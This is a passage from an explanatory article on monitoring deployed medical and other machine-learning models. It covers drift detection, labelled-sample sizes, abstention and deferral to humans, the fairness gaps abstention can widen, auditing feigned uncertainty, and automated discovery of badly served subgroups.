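1. It takes a batch of familiar cases, draws many models from the range, and records the highest share of cases on which any of them disagrees with the main model.
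2. It repeats this for many batches, which shows how much disagreement is normal.
3. It calculates the same figure for a batch of new cases and raises a flag if the figure is higher than in, say, 90% of the familiar batches.

For example, if disagreement stayed below 18% in nine out of ten familiar batches, the monitor flags a new batch where it reaches 26%. With the threshold at 18%, a hospital that ran the check weekly would get about five false alarms a year.

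The researchers compared D3M with drift tests and with Detectron, an older disagreement method that needs the training data and further training during use. Accuracy had fallen in all three tests below. The table shows how often each method raised a flag after 50 unlabelled cases.

| Method | Heart disease records, other hospitals | Everyday photographs, collected anew | Lymph node slides, other hospitals |
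|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier that tells old cases from new | 98% | 4% | 59% |
| Comparison of predictions | 46% | 12% | 87% |
| Detectron | 82% | 83% | 96% |
| D3M | 69% | 74% | 99% |

Most drift tests missed the change because the new photographs look so much like the old ones, but the models' disagreement revealed it. D3M was less reliable on the heart disease records, where its detection rate varied widely between repeated runs. For single cases, Stanford HAI's *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* (2026) describes an ensemble that assesses how uncertain another system's predictions of brain bleeds are, so that clinicians get a warning while reading the scan.

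### When the outcome changes but the inputs do not

Suppose a model predicts which patients will need a transfer to intensive care. It correctly gives 200 of 1,000 patients an 80% risk and the other 800 a 5% risk. If it predicts a transfer only for the first group, it is right for 160 + 760 = 920 patients, or 92%. The hospital then opens monitored beds on its ordinary wards, and only 30% of the first group and 2% of the second need a transfer. The same predictions are now right for 60 + 784 = 844 patients, or 84.4%.

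The patients' readings have not changed, so a drift test has nothing to detect. The model's outputs have not changed either, so average confidence still gives 92%, thresholded confidence still gives an 8% error rate, and predictions from a group of models differ no more than before. Dolin and colleagues use the term "concept drift" for a change in P(outcome | inputs) while P(inputs) stays the same. No calculation on the inputs and outputs alone can reveal it, but a nurse who knows about the new beds could warn the developers immediately.

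Garg and colleagues proved a general version of this limit. A method that must work for any classifier cannot determine accuracy on new data from the old data and the new inputs alone, even if it knows both completely. It also needs assumptions about how the data changed that leave exactly one possible relation between inputs and outcomes.

The limit also applies when the inputs do change, because the same change can have two explanations. For example, suppose a model diagnoses an illness whenever a blood test is positive. In the old data, half of the patients were ill, and the test was positive for 90% of the ill and 30% of the healthy, so the model was right 80% of the time. Overall, 60% of tests were positive in the old data, but only 36% are in the new data.

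- The illness may have become rarer, while ill and healthy people test positive as often as before. This is label shift. The new figure then implies that 10% of patients are ill, and the model's accuracy is 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.7 = 72%.
- The clinic may be seeing different people, while a given test result means the same as before. This is covariate shift. A positive result is still right 75% of the time and a negative one 87.5%, so accuracy is 0.36 × 0.75 + 0.64 × 0.875 = 83%.

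The unlabelled data are consistent with either an eight-point fall in accuracy or a three-point rise. Every estimator relies on an assumption to choose between such possibilities, whether or not its developers state it. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) notes that average and thresholded confidence both assume covariate shift. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) describes a method that compares the new confidence scores with the old mix of classes, which assumes that the mix has stayed about the same.

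### What monitoring found in hospitals

Real changes often show up in a model's outputs. In 2023, researchers ran Google's breast-screening system at 12 NHS screening sites in London without letting it affect anyone's care. They had set its threshold using mammograms from 2016. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) reports that after about two weeks the system was recommending further tests for 11.3% of women at one of the two screening services and 12.3% at the other. The first human readers recommended them for 3.8% and 5.3%.

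After the researchers raised the threshold, the system's recall rates fell to 6.7% and 10%. The system had still ranked cases well, with an AUROC of 0.98 in both the older data and the new deployment. Counting positive outputs had been enough to reveal the problem, long before anyone could know about cancers that might appear between screenings. The human readers' rates helped to interpret that count, since a real rise in cancer should have raised their rates as well as the system's.

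Counting is a weaker safeguard if nobody has agreed to act on the count. AI in Medicine's *Dataset Shift in Clinical AI* describes how the University of Michigan Hospital switched off a sepsis alert in April 2020, after a surge in false alarms during the Covid-19 pandemic. *Monitoring Deployed AI Systems in Health Care* (Keyes, Callahan and colleagues, 2025) reports that each monitoring plan at Stanford Health Care specifies in advance what to measure, when to review it, who must respond and how.

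Even people who have the outcomes can miss a decline if they track the wrong measure. Kopanitsa's four systems ran for 18 to 24 months with unchanged models, and the table covers three of them. The calibration slope is 1 when predicted risks are spread correctly and below 1 when high predicted risks are too high and low ones are too low.

| System | Measure | Before deployment | First six months | Later |
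|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deterioration on wards | AUROC | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| | Calibration slope | 1.01 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| Sepsis | AUROC | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| | Calibration slope | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.69 |
| Risk from scans | AUROC | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.79 |
| | Calibration slope | 1.03 | 0.95 | 0.89 |

In the first two systems, calibration clearly worsened while the AUROC barely changed. Staff who monitored only the AUROC would have noticed the decline months late. Missing inputs and data delays increased before or alongside the loss of calibration, and software can measure both before outcomes are known. Changes in patients' demographics were a much weaker sign. These are only correlations, and Kopanitsa excluded systems that had been retrained or adjusted, so the study may overstate how far a well-maintained system declines.

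*Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* shows that a model's practical error can grow large even when it still ranks patients as well as before. The researchers trained a model on emergency visits from 2016 and 2017 and ran it on data from 2018 to 2023. Its AUROC rose slightly in the later period, from 0.860 to 0.875, but its average daily error in predicting how many beds the hospital would need rose from 0.04 to 7.42.

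### How many labelled cases are enough

A random sample of new cases with correct labels measures accuracy directly, whatever has changed. The number of cases needed for a given margin of error e, with 95% confidence, is about:

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / e²

Here p is the expected accuracy. If p is 90%, a margin of error of five percentage points requires 139 cases, two points requires 865, and one point requires 3,458. When nobody has a good guess for p, 0.5 is the safest value because it gives the largest sample. Luis and colleagues used 0.5 and planned for 383 X-rays for each type of patient or image they wanted to cover.

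A clinic may care less about a model's exact accuracy than whether it has fallen too far. Dolin and colleagues suggest testing whether the drop exceeds a limit that the clinic sets in advance. If accuracy used to be 90%, a test with a 5% false-alarm rate needs about 250 labelled cases for an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 85%. Detecting a fall to 88% takes about 1,470 cases.

Rare illnesses need far larger samples, because only patients who have the illness can be used to measure how many cases the model misses. Measuring a sensitivity of about 90% to within five points requires 139 cancers. Screening in the whole London deployment found 73 cancers among 9,266 women, or 0.79%. At that rate, a sample would need about 17,600 women to include 139 cancers. As with conformal cut-offs, each group of patients needs its own sample.

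Large numbers of predictions can also make an estimate look more precise than it is. *A global log for medical AI* (2025) describes an intensive care system in Bern, Switzerland, that updated its predictions every five minutes. In three months it produced 223,840 records from only 212 patient admissions. Successive predictions for one patient tend to be right or wrong together, so the researchers calculated their margins of error by resampling whole patients.

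Staff can make better use of a small labelling budget by checking doubtful cases more often, provided that they also check some confident ones. Suppose a monitor flags 2,000 of 10,000 cases. Reviewers label 100 flagged cases and find 30 errors, then label 100 unflagged cases and find 4. Weighting each rate by its share of all cases gives the overall error rate:

0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 4% = 9.2%

Pooling the 200 labels without weights would give 17%. Labelling only flagged cases would miss the errors made with high confidence, which are more than a third of all errors here.

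The labels must also be independent of the model. Suppose 60 of 100 patients who trigger an alert would deteriorate without treatment, and prompt treatment saves 30 of them. The records then show 30 correct alerts instead of 60, so a useful model looks poor. Doctors who review the records can correct for this by judging whether each patient was in danger when the alert came. But reviewers who can see the model's answer may learn to go along with it. At one of Luis and colleagues' two sites, readers accepted the products' answers more and more often over three months, which the researchers take as a sign of growing automation bias.

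## What happens to flagged cases, and which groups are flagged

A flag is useful only if the person who receives the case can improve on the model's answer. Often they can't, and even a good detector can create a lot of needless work for staff.

### The cost of false alarms

Suppose a system gets 100 of 10,000 inputs wrong, and a detector catches 95 of these errors but also flags 5% of the 9,900 correct cases. Staff receive 590 flags, of which only 95 (16%) are real errors. At five minutes each, checking them takes 49 hours, or about half an hour for every error found. A stricter threshold might catch 80% of the errors and wrongly flag 1% of the correct cases. Staff would then get 179 flags, 45% of them real errors, but the detector would miss 20 errors instead of 5.

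Reviewers also make mistakes. Suppose they are right on 60% of the flagged cases the model got wrong, which are often hard for people too, and on 90% of the flagged cases it got right. Across the 590 flagged cases, they would correct 57 of the model's errors but replace about 50 right answers with wrong ones. The total number of errors would fall only from 100 to about 93.

Frequent false alarms may also make people take later flags less seriously. In the legal analysis *Unequal Uncertainty*, Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) note that a warning's effect depends partly on how often warnings appear.

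### How people respond to a withheld answer

Simulations of abstention usually assume that when an AI withholds a prediction, people decide the case as they would with no AI. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption with 259 clinicians in nine US states. The clinicians read descriptions of real patients in hospital with acute respiratory failure (severe shortness of breath). Each patient could have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, any combination of the three, or none. Each disease had its own treatment, and a model scored each disease separately.

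All 259 clinicians first treated three patients without AI. For the next six, 125 clinicians received all the model's predictions. The other 134 used a version that withheld some predictions and showed "the model defers to you" instead. The researchers knew the right diagnoses, so they could withhold every wrong prediction, and a few right ones to imitate an imperfect detector. The table covers only treatment decisions for which the model's prediction was wrong or was one of those few right ones.

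| | No AI | Predictions shown | Predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Treatment given when not needed | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Treatment missed when needed | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Withholding the predictions prevented the extra needless treatments but none of the extra missed ones. Clinicians may have taken the message that a prediction was withheld as a sign that the patient did not have the disease, although they had all confirmed beforehand that it did not mean this. For these patients, a missed treatment may do more harm than a needless one.

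The cases without AI always came first, so tiredness could explain part of the rise in missed treatments. Experience may also matter, since missed treatments rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used such a tool in practice, but by only 2 points among those who had. The experienced clinicians were also older and more often physicians, so it is unclear whether training would produce the same benefit.

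In another experiment, people made more accurate decisions when told that an AI had deferred. Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, asked 198 people whether photographs from automatic wildlife cameras showed an animal. The researchers chose photographs on which the AI had deferred and its model was right half the time. People were right 58.4% of the time with no message and 61.9% when told that the AI had deferred, perhaps because they concentrated harder on photographs they expected to be difficult.

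People were less accurate when they saw the model's guess. On photographs that the model got wrong, people who received only its guess were right 41.9% of the time, which is worse than tossing a coin. Wrong guesses lowered accuracy more than correct guesses raised it, because when the model was right, people tended to reach the same answer without seeing its guess.

The number of decisions per case may explain why the deferral message worked better here. Each photograph required one decision, so withholding the guess removed the model's influence. The clinicians still had the model's scores for the other diseases, which may have drawn their attention to those diseases.

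### Learning to defer

A confidence threshold sends people the cases in which the model has low confidence, and people may find those cases hard too. When Bondi and colleagues hid the model's prediction, people correctly classified 66.3% of the photographs that the model got right, but only 50.5% of those it got wrong.

Learning to defer is a method that takes the person's likely accuracy into account. If the cost of asking is on the same scale as the probabilities, the system should defer when:

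P(person is right | x) − cost of asking > P(model is right | x)

Suppose deferring to a radiologist is worthwhile only if the radiologist is more accurate than the model by over 5 percentage points. On blurred X-rays, the model is right 70% of the time and the radiologist 65%, so the system should keep these cases. On children's X-rays, the model is right 85% of the time and the radiologist 97%, so the system should defer. A calibrated model with a confidence threshold of 80% would instead defer on the blurred X-rays and keep the children's.

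Developers can train a model to predict and defer at the same time, and Mozannar and Sontag published a method for this in 2020. Bondi and colleagues used a simpler rule with an existing model, whose score runs from 0 (no animal) to 1 (animal):

defer if θ₁ ≤ score ≤ θ₂

Their software tested many pairs of limits on photographs with known answers and past human labels to find the pair with the highest combined accuracy that did not defer too many photographs. The researchers chose a rule that deferred about 1%, which would reduce the number people check from about 109,000 a month to 1,000. The model was right on 97.8% of the photographs it kept and 57.7% of those it deferred.

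Such rules rely on records of past human decisions, usually made without AI. Both experiments found that people decide differently when they know an AI system has deferred a case to them, so the records may poorly predict how well people will judge deferred cases. The records can also contain people's prejudices. *Classification with abstention but without disparities* (Schreuder and Chzhen, 2021) describes an argument by Madras and colleagues that training can account for these prejudices. For example, the system could decide cases itself when a particular reviewer tends to judge them unfairly. But this would require reliable evidence of what the fair decisions were.

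### Medical AI that states its doubt

A system can also give an answer and state how unsure it is. In March 2026, a team led by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) proposed such a design for medical AI. MIT News' *How to create “humble” AI* explains that the system checks whether its confidence exceeds what the evidence supports. If so, it can flag the mismatch, request specific tests or facts about the patient's history, or recommend a specialist. One of the researchers, Maximin Lange, told Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) that disagreeing with a fluent system takes a lot of effort on a busy shift. Lange thinks the system should show its uncertainty so that doctors do not have to second-guess it constantly.

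BODHI, the team's version for language models, works through instructions, without retraining. According to The Brighter Side of News' *MIT researchers look to create a more 'humble' AI*, the model first estimates its uncertainty, lists missing information, writes one or two clarifying questions and notes any danger signs. It then writes a reply in one of four styles, depending on its confidence and the complexity of the case. When the case is complex and its confidence is low, it recommends involving a human expert.

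In *An Engineering Framework for Curiosity Driven and Humble AI in Clinical Decision Support* (2026), Arslan and colleagues tested BODHI on 200 difficult written cases with two older OpenAI models.

| | GPT-4.1-mini, before | GPT-4.1-mini, with BODHI | GPT-4o-mini, before | GPT-4o-mini, with BODHI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replies with suitable clarifying questions | 7.8% | 97.3% | 0.0% | 73.5% |
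| Overall quality score | 2.5% | 19.1% | 0.0% | 2.2% |

Scores for communication fell by about 12 percentage points for both models, which the researchers consider an expected cost of more cautious replies.

The increase in questions is weak evidence that the models became better at recognising their own uncertainty, because the instructions told them to write questions. Critical Data's *BODHI Framework*, the team's page, calls the results preliminary and suggests that models should nearly always ask questions in difficult cases like those tested. But the test included only difficult cases, so it can't show whether the system avoids needless questions in simple ones. If it asks too many, doctors will face the same problem as the staff with 495 false alarms. The test also didn't measure how doctors respond to the questions. In March 2026, the team was working to introduce the design to clinicians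 at Beth Israel Lahey Health, a hospital group in Massachusetts.

### How abstention can widen a gap

Even if reviewers handle every withheld case perfectly, some groups can benefit much more than others. In the earlier example of 1,000 cases, abstaining on 200 cut the selective risk from 10% to 5%. Suppose 800 of the 1,000 cases come from group A and 200 from group B.

| | Group A | Group B | Total |
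|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Errors before abstention | 60 (7.5%) | 40 (20%) | 100 (10%) |
| Cases withheld | 150 | 50 | 200 |
| Errors among withheld cases | 45 | 15 | 60 |
| Cases answered | 650 | 150 | 800 |
| Errors among answered cases | 15 (2.3%) | 25 (16.7%) | 40 (5%) |

Both groups' error rates fell after abstention, but group B's went from 2.7 to 7.2 times group A's. The system withheld 75% of group A's errors and only 37.5% of group B's.

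Group B also has to wait for a person more often, because the system withheld 25% of group B's cases and 19% of group A's. Most of group B's errors still went out without a warning, so counting only flags could make the system seem more careful with that group than it was. Differences in flag rates are common in face analysis, where, according to the computer scientists in The Conversation, many systems are less confident about darker and female faces than about white male ones.

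Jones, Sagawa and colleagues found such widening gaps in five datasets (*Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, 2020). In each dataset, models tend to rely on a misleading clue. For example, doctors often treat fluid around the lungs with a chest tube, so a model may learn to look for the tube. It then does badly on patients with fluid but no tube, who may still be undiagnosed. The researchers formed groups by combining the right answer with the clue, such as "fluid, no device", and measured how the least accurate group fared as the system abstained more.

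| Dataset | Task | Misleading clue | Accuracy in the worst group as abstention rises |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Recognise hair colour | Gender | Falls |
| Waterbirds | Tell water birds from land birds | Background | Mixed |
| CheXpert-device | Detect fluid around the lungs | Chest tube or other device | Mixed |
| CivilComments | Detect toxic comments | Mention of Christianity | Mixed |
| MultiNLI | Judge whether one sentence follows from another | Negation words | Rises slowly |

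On MultiNLI, abstaining on half of all cases raised the worst group's accuracy from 65% to 75%, but the second-worst group's accuracy rose from 77% to 95%.

The researchers compared each system with an imaginary one that gives the same numbers of right and wrong answers but withholds cases without regard to group. In the example with groups A and B, the imaginary system would leave about 24 errors in group A and 16 in group B, for error rates of 3.7% and 10.6%. On all five datasets, the real systems did substantially worse for the worst group than the imaginary ones.

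### Why confident errors matter

Jones and colleagues explain these results with margins. An answer's margin is its confidence if the answer is right and minus its confidence if it is wrong, on a scale where zero means a 50/50 guess. With a threshold of τ, the system withholds every answer with a margin between −τ and τ. The accuracy of the rest is:

accuracy = share of margins above τ / (share above τ + share below −τ)

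A plot of a group's margins often looks like a hill. If the centre of the hill is well to the right of zero, few of the model's wrong answers are confident, so abstention removes most of the wrong answers. If the centre is to the left of zero, the model is usually wrong about the group, and its confident answers are wrong even more often. The table shows this for three invented groups whose margins follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1.

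| Centre of the hill | Accuracy without abstention | Accuracy with τ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84.1% | 95.6% |
| 0.25 | 59.9% | 68.2% |
| −0.25 | 40.1% | 31.8% |

Abstention makes answers more accurate for the first two groups and less accurate for the third. It also widens the relative gap between the first two, with the second group's error rate going from 2.5 times the first's to about 7 times.

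Jones and colleagues proved that when the distribution of margins is symmetric and meets a condition on its shape, as bell curves do, more abstention always raises accuracy that starts above 50% and lowers accuracy that starts below it. They also proved that if two groups have bell curves of the same width, the less accurate group never does better than it would under the imaginary system that ignores groups. Real margins are often lopsided, so a group's accuracy can rise and then fall as abstention increases.

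The researchers' remedy is to equalise accuracy before the system abstains at all. Ordinary training minimises the average error over all cases. They instead used a method that minimises the error of whichever group is doing worst:

loss = largest average error of any group

This made accuracy much more similar across groups. Abstention then improved the worst group's accuracy on all five datasets, at about the same rate as in the imaginary system. Small gaps remained on two of the datasets. The method needs a group label for every training case, but not for new cases.

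The five datasets are poor evidence of how often abstention widens gaps in practice, because the researchers chose ones where earlier work had shown that models rely on misleading clues. They also studied only the accuracy of the remaining answers, not the harm to people for whom the system withheld an answer.

### Setting abstention rates for each group

Developers can also control how often the system abstains for each group. Schreuder and Chzhen describe a method that minimises selective risk under two conditions for every group s:

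P(system answers | group s) = a rate the developers choose for that group

P(favourable answer | system answers, group s) = P(favourable answer | system answers)

The second condition is statistical parity among the people who get an automatic answer. The method works with any model that produces scores. It needs unlabelled cases from each group but no new labels. It gives each group its own range of scores in which the system abstains, so the system has to know a person's group, as in group-conditional conformal prediction. Requiring statistical parity usually reduces accuracy somewhat. In the researchers' experiments, moderate abstention was enough to recover the lost accuracy.

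The second condition doesn't cover what reviewers do with the withheld cases. Suppose a lender has 1,000 applicants from each of two groups, and its system decides 800 cases in each group and approves 400 of them. If reviewers then approve 60% of the remaining 200 applicants from one group and 20% from the other, the final approval rates are 52% and 44%. Schreuder and Chzhen warn that their method assumes the withheld cases are treated fairly and accurately.

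The computer scientists writing in The Conversation instead propose software that looks for differences in accuracy between protected groups and passes some decisions to people, so that the remaining automatic decisions are equally accurate for each group. They acknowledge that the potential for bias remains, concentrated in the smaller number of decisions that people make.

That number may be large for the group for which the model is less accurate. In the example with groups A and B, the system would have to reduce group B's error rate from 16.7% to 2.3%. If 30% of the additional withheld cases were errors, as in the first 50, it would need to withhold about 78 more. People would then review 64% of group B's cases and 19% of group A's. This could work well for content moderation, where people are often better than software at interpreting a post in context. For loan applicants, it could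 mean that one group routinely waits much longer for a decision.

### Withholding a prediction or adding a warning

A lender can instead show every prediction and add a warning to the uncertain ones. Sargeant and colleagues call this selective friction and compare it with abstention under UK law, using hypothetical examples about consumer credit and predicting whether an offender will reoffend.

Under the Equality Act 2010, a rule that appears neutral can be unlawful as indirect discrimination if it puts people with a protected characteristic, such as race or sex, at a particular disadvantage. Suppose a lender's training data include few borrowers from an ethnic minority, so the model is often uncertain about them. If the system sends uncertain cases to a loan officer for manual review, these applicants will be sent more often. They will wait longer, and their results will depend more on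 which officer they get.

The lender can defend the rule as a proportionate way to reduce errors, but it would have to explain why less discriminatory options were not good enough. Sargeant and colleagues suggest recalibrating the model, setting a threshold for each group, or using warnings. They consider warnings easier to defend than abstention, because all applicants go through the same process and the loan officer still sees the prediction.

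It is less clear that warnings lead to better decisions. In the wildlife experiment, the average results imply that people were right about 59% of the time when they saw both the model's guess and a message about deferral, compared with 61.9% when they saw only the message. However, the researchers chose photographs on which the model's guesses were no better than chance. An uncertain prediction about a loan might be right 65% of the time, so hiding it would discard useful information.

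A warning may also encourage a loan officer to reject someone the model would have accepted. Sargeant and colleagues cite Angelova and colleagues, who found that most human overrides were no better than random or favoured groups that already had an advantage. Sargeant and colleagues also discuss *State v Loomis*, in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a reoffending score at sentencing if it came with five written warnings. They doubt that the warnings make judges much more sceptical, because judges have little ability to evaluate the tool and tend to stay close to a score once they know it.

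### Detecting feigned uncertainty

A provider can also use abstention to discriminate on purpose, as in the earlier example of a lender whose model reports low confidence for applicants it usually assesses correctly. The lender could put these applicants through extra checks and delays until many give up. Its records would show few rejections, and the lender could describe the delays as caution.

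In *Confidential Guardian*, Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues (2025) lowered a credit model's confidence for a group that made up 2.2% of applicants. Overall accuracy was 91.7% before the change and 91.8% after it, and accuracy within the group also hardly changed, so an auditor who compared only error rates would not detect the change.

A calibration check can expose the change, and the researchers propose the following procedure:

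1. An outside auditor supplies reference cases with known answers.
2. The provider commits to a particular model and runs it on these cases.
3. Software calculates the gap between confidence and accuracy in each confidence bin.
4. The model passes if no bin has a gap above a publicly known limit.

The provider may not want to reveal its model, and the auditor can't trust the scores the provider reports without checking them. The procedure therefore uses a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method for proving that a calculation is correct without revealing the private information used in it. The auditor learns only whether the model passed.

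Checking each bin separately matters when the affected group is small. On the credit data, the expected calibration error, which averages over all the bins, rose from 0.9% to 2.9%, still below the 4% to 10% that Guo and colleagues found in many ordinary models. But in the bin with most of the affected applicants, the gap between confidence and accuracy was 11 percentage points. In a test on photographs of faces, where the researchers lowered confidence for white men, the gap was 33 points.

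The reference cases must include enough people from the affected group, or the check will miss the problem. A failed check does not prove dishonesty, since many models are poorly calibrated for innocent reasons. The cryptography is slow for large models, taking about 0.4 seconds per credit record but 333 seconds per face photograph. Checking 1,000 records would take about seven minutes, and 1,000 photographs nearly four days.

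A model can also pass the check but be uncertain about one group for a reason the provider could fix. If a lender never collects enough data about some applicants, its model may correctly report 60% confidence in their cases and send nearly all of them to manual review. An auditor would have to compare abstention rates between groups to find this, and ask why the lender had not collected better data.

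## Automated search for groups a model serves badly

Comparing error or abstention rates between groups requires choosing the groups first, and the obvious choices can miss the people a model serves worst. Suppose a model is right for 90% of rural men and of urban women but only 70% of rural women and of urban men, and the four groups are the same size. Its accuracy is then 80% for men, women, rural people and urban people, so comparing by sex or by area alone shows no difference.

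Subgroup discovery, also called slice discovery, is an automated search for sets of similar cases on which a model does worse than average. Some programs search combinations of recorded attributes, such as sex and housing. Others cluster images or texts by features that a neural network computes from them, and need no recorded attributes. Either way, measuring how badly the model serves a group requires cases with known correct answers.

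### Searching combinations of recorded attributes

Siegl, Coşkun and colleagues (2025), in *SubROC*, describe a search for models that sort cases into two classes, such as ill and healthy. It works as follows:

1. Divide the labelled data at random into four equal parts, for training the model, searching for groups, testing the groups and evaluating the final results.
2. Turn the attributes into conditions, such as "female" or "aged 20 to 29", and form groups by combining up to four of them.
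3. Score every group in the search part and keep the 100 with the highest scores.
4. For each of these groups, draw 1,000 random sets of people from the testing part, with the same size and the same mix of ill and healthy people as the group.
5. Calculate the share of random sets on which the model does at least as badly as on the group. This share is the group's p-value.
6. Discard groups whose p-values are too high, after correcting for the number of groups tested.

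The score in step 3 can use the AUROC, which here measures how well the model ranks ill people above healthy ones:

score = n^α × b^β × (AUROC for everyone − AUROC for the group)

Here n is the number of people in the group, b is the size of its smaller class divided by the size of its larger one, and α and β set how much size and balance count. Suppose the overall AUROC is 0.90 and both α and β are 1. A group of 25 people, one of them ill, with an AUROC of 0.10 scores 25 × 0.04 × 0.80 = 0.8. A group of 400 people, 100 of them ill, with an AUROC of 0.80 scores 400 × 0.33 × 0.10 = 13. The weights favour the larger group because an AUROC that depends on one ill person is mostly due to chance.

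The program can skip many groups without scoring them. With these weights, n × b is never more than twice the size of the smaller class, so if a group contains five ill people, no narrower group within it can score more than 10 × 0.90 = 9. Once the program has found 100 groups with higher scores, it can skip all the narrower groups within this one. In the most favourable AUROC test, such shortcuts cut the search time from about 20 hours to 12 minutes, but they slowed some other searches.

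Siegl and colleagues tried the method on a census dataset of 48,842 people. Without the weights, the five highest-scoring groups averaged 27 people each, and none passed the significance test. With the weights and an adjustment against overlapping groups, 77 of the top 100 passed. But the top five then averaged 6,492 people, more than half of the people in the data used for the search, and their AUROC was only 0.06 below the overall figure. The settings therefore partly determine whether the search returns small groups with severe failures or large groups with mild ones.

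In another test, the researchers reversed the model's scores for 54 people who shared a combination of attributes. The full method ranked this group first when it used the AUROC, but did not find the group when it used two other measures of accuracy.

### Growing a tree of errors

*FairTree* (Debelak, 2026) instead adapts a method for finding exam questions that are unfairly hard for some test takers. The program checks each attribute, splits the cases into the two groups whose model errors differ most clearly, and repeats the process within each group. The result is a decision tree whose branches describe the groups. The program does not need age to be divided into bands beforehand. Such bands could hide a problem that starts in the middle of one.

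For example, suppose software grades 100 essays, and a developer wants to know whether its errors depend on the author's age. The program sorts the essays by age, subtracts the average error from each error, and adds up the results from the youngest author to the oldest. It then calculates:

W = largest distance of the running total from zero / (standard deviation of the errors × √n)

If the software's errors average 0.2 points below the overall average for the 50 youngest authors and 0.2 above it for the 50 oldest, the running total reaches about −10 at the midpoint. With a standard deviation of 0.5, W is 10 / (0.5 × 10) = 2. This exceeds 1.36, the threshold for a 5% false-alarm rate, so the program splits the authors by age at that midpoint.

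A second calculation uses squared errors to find groups whose grades are erratic. This distinguishes software that consistently marks non-native speakers too low from software that marks some of them accurately and others arbitrarily. Adjusting the scores might correct consistently low grades, but it would not make erratic grades reliable.

Errors that affect small groups are hard to detect. In Debelak's simulations with 500 essays and a difference of 0.25 points, the method flagged a problem 91% of the time when the affected group had 100 members, but only 32% of the time when it had 50. The method can also attribute a problem to the wrong characteristic. In one simulation, the software marked essays on a certain topic too low, and boys and girls tended to choose different topics. The method always detected a problem but identified its source in only 66% of runs.

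### Why long searches find false groups

A program that tests enough groups will find some that the model appears to serve badly just by chance. Suppose a dataset has ten attributes with four values each. There are 40 groups defined by a single value, 720 defined by a combination of two and 7,680 by a combination of three, or 8,440 in total. If the model works equally well for everyone, a test with a 5% false-alarm rate would flag about 422 of these groups.

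Debelak's simulations tested SliceLine, an existing search program, on 100 essays with no real difference between groups. With a threshold tuned for sensitivity, SliceLine flagged at least one group in 94% of runs, while the two versions of FairTree flagged one in 2% and 4%. SliceLine's default threshold produced no false alarms in the simulations, but it also missed every real difference.

FairTree uses the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted false-alarm rate by the number of tests. For 8,440 groups, each p-value would have to be below 0.05 / 8,440, or about 0.000006. This keeps the chance of any false discovery below 5%, but it makes real problems in small groups much harder to confirm.

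SubROC reduces the number of tests by checking only the top 100 groups, using people who played no part in the search. It also uses a more lenient correction, the Benjamini–Yekutieli method, which limits the average share of false discoveries among the groups it reports. The program sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest k for which:

k-th p-value ≤ k × 0.05 / (100 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100))

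It then reports the first k groups. For 40 groups to pass, the 40th p-value must be at most 0.0039. But holding back data for testing leaves less for the search, which is a serious problem in small datasets. In a credit dataset of 690 people, a search using the AUROC returned 41 groups, and none passed.

Even a real gap usually looks larger in the search data than it is, because the search tends to pick groups in which the model also made extra errors by chance. Developers therefore need cases that the search didn't use, both to confirm that a gap exists and to measure its size.

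### Clustering cases without recorded attributes

A hospital may have thousands of X-rays and no record of which group of them shows a pacemaker. Domino, a program from Stanford University, can look for groups like this in the images themselves. Stanford AI Lab's *Discovering systematic errors with cross-modal embeddings* describes its three steps. First, a separate network trained on images and text together converts each image into features. A clustering algorithm then looks for groups of images that have similar features and on which the model being tested makes similar errors. Finally, the program describes each group with the text whose features are closest to the group's.

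The clustering algorithm assumes that each group has a typical range of features, predictions and correct labels. Later researchers removed the correct labels, so that the software could also assign new, unlabelled cases to groups. In their version, the fit between a case and a group is:

fit = P(group) × P(features | group) × P(prediction | group)^γ

The number γ controls how strongly the model's predictions influence the groups. The algorithm uses only the images' features when γ is zero and separates cases mainly by the model's predictions when γ is large.

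Researchers can't easily measure how many groups such a program misses, because nobody has a complete list of a real model's weaknesses. The Stanford team therefore trained 1,235 models to do badly on groups chosen in advance, using photographs, medical images and medical measurements over time. Domino was the best of the methods tested, but it found only 36% of the groups, so a search that returns nothing is weak evidence that a model has no badly served groups.

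### Fifteen groups of chest X-rays

In a recent study of a medical model, clustering revealed the largest gaps in accuracy. Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, tested a model that detects an enlarged heart, using 223,228 chest X-rays. They trained the model on 178,684 images, used clustering to form 15 groups from another 22,263, and measured accuracy in each group on the remaining 22,281. For comparison, they formed 17 groups using one recorded attribute each, such as sex, race, age, another illness or the angle of the X-ray.

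| | Discovered groups | Groups from recorded attributes |
|---|---|---|
| Images per group | 223–4,354 | 711–18,894 |
| Share with an enlarged heart | 8–61% | 10–24% |
| Accuracy | 0.61–0.92 | 0.80–0.94 |
| Sensitivity (share of enlarged hearts detected) | 0.10–0.98 | 0.39–0.60 |
| AUROC | 0.67–0.89 | 0.82–0.88 |
| Groups with significantly different accuracy from the rest | 11 of 15 | 8 of 17 |

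(The paper's summary gives the highest accuracy among discovered groups as 0.90, but its detailed results give 0.92.)

The researchers conclude that clustering reveals larger failures than the usual comparisons. They also compared each group with the recorded attributes to see what its members shared. The angle of the X-ray and the presence of tubes or other devices explained many groups, while race and sex explained little. The descriptions of seven of the 15 groups include the word "unknown" because the recorded attributes did not fully account for the grouping.

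### How much of the gap is built in

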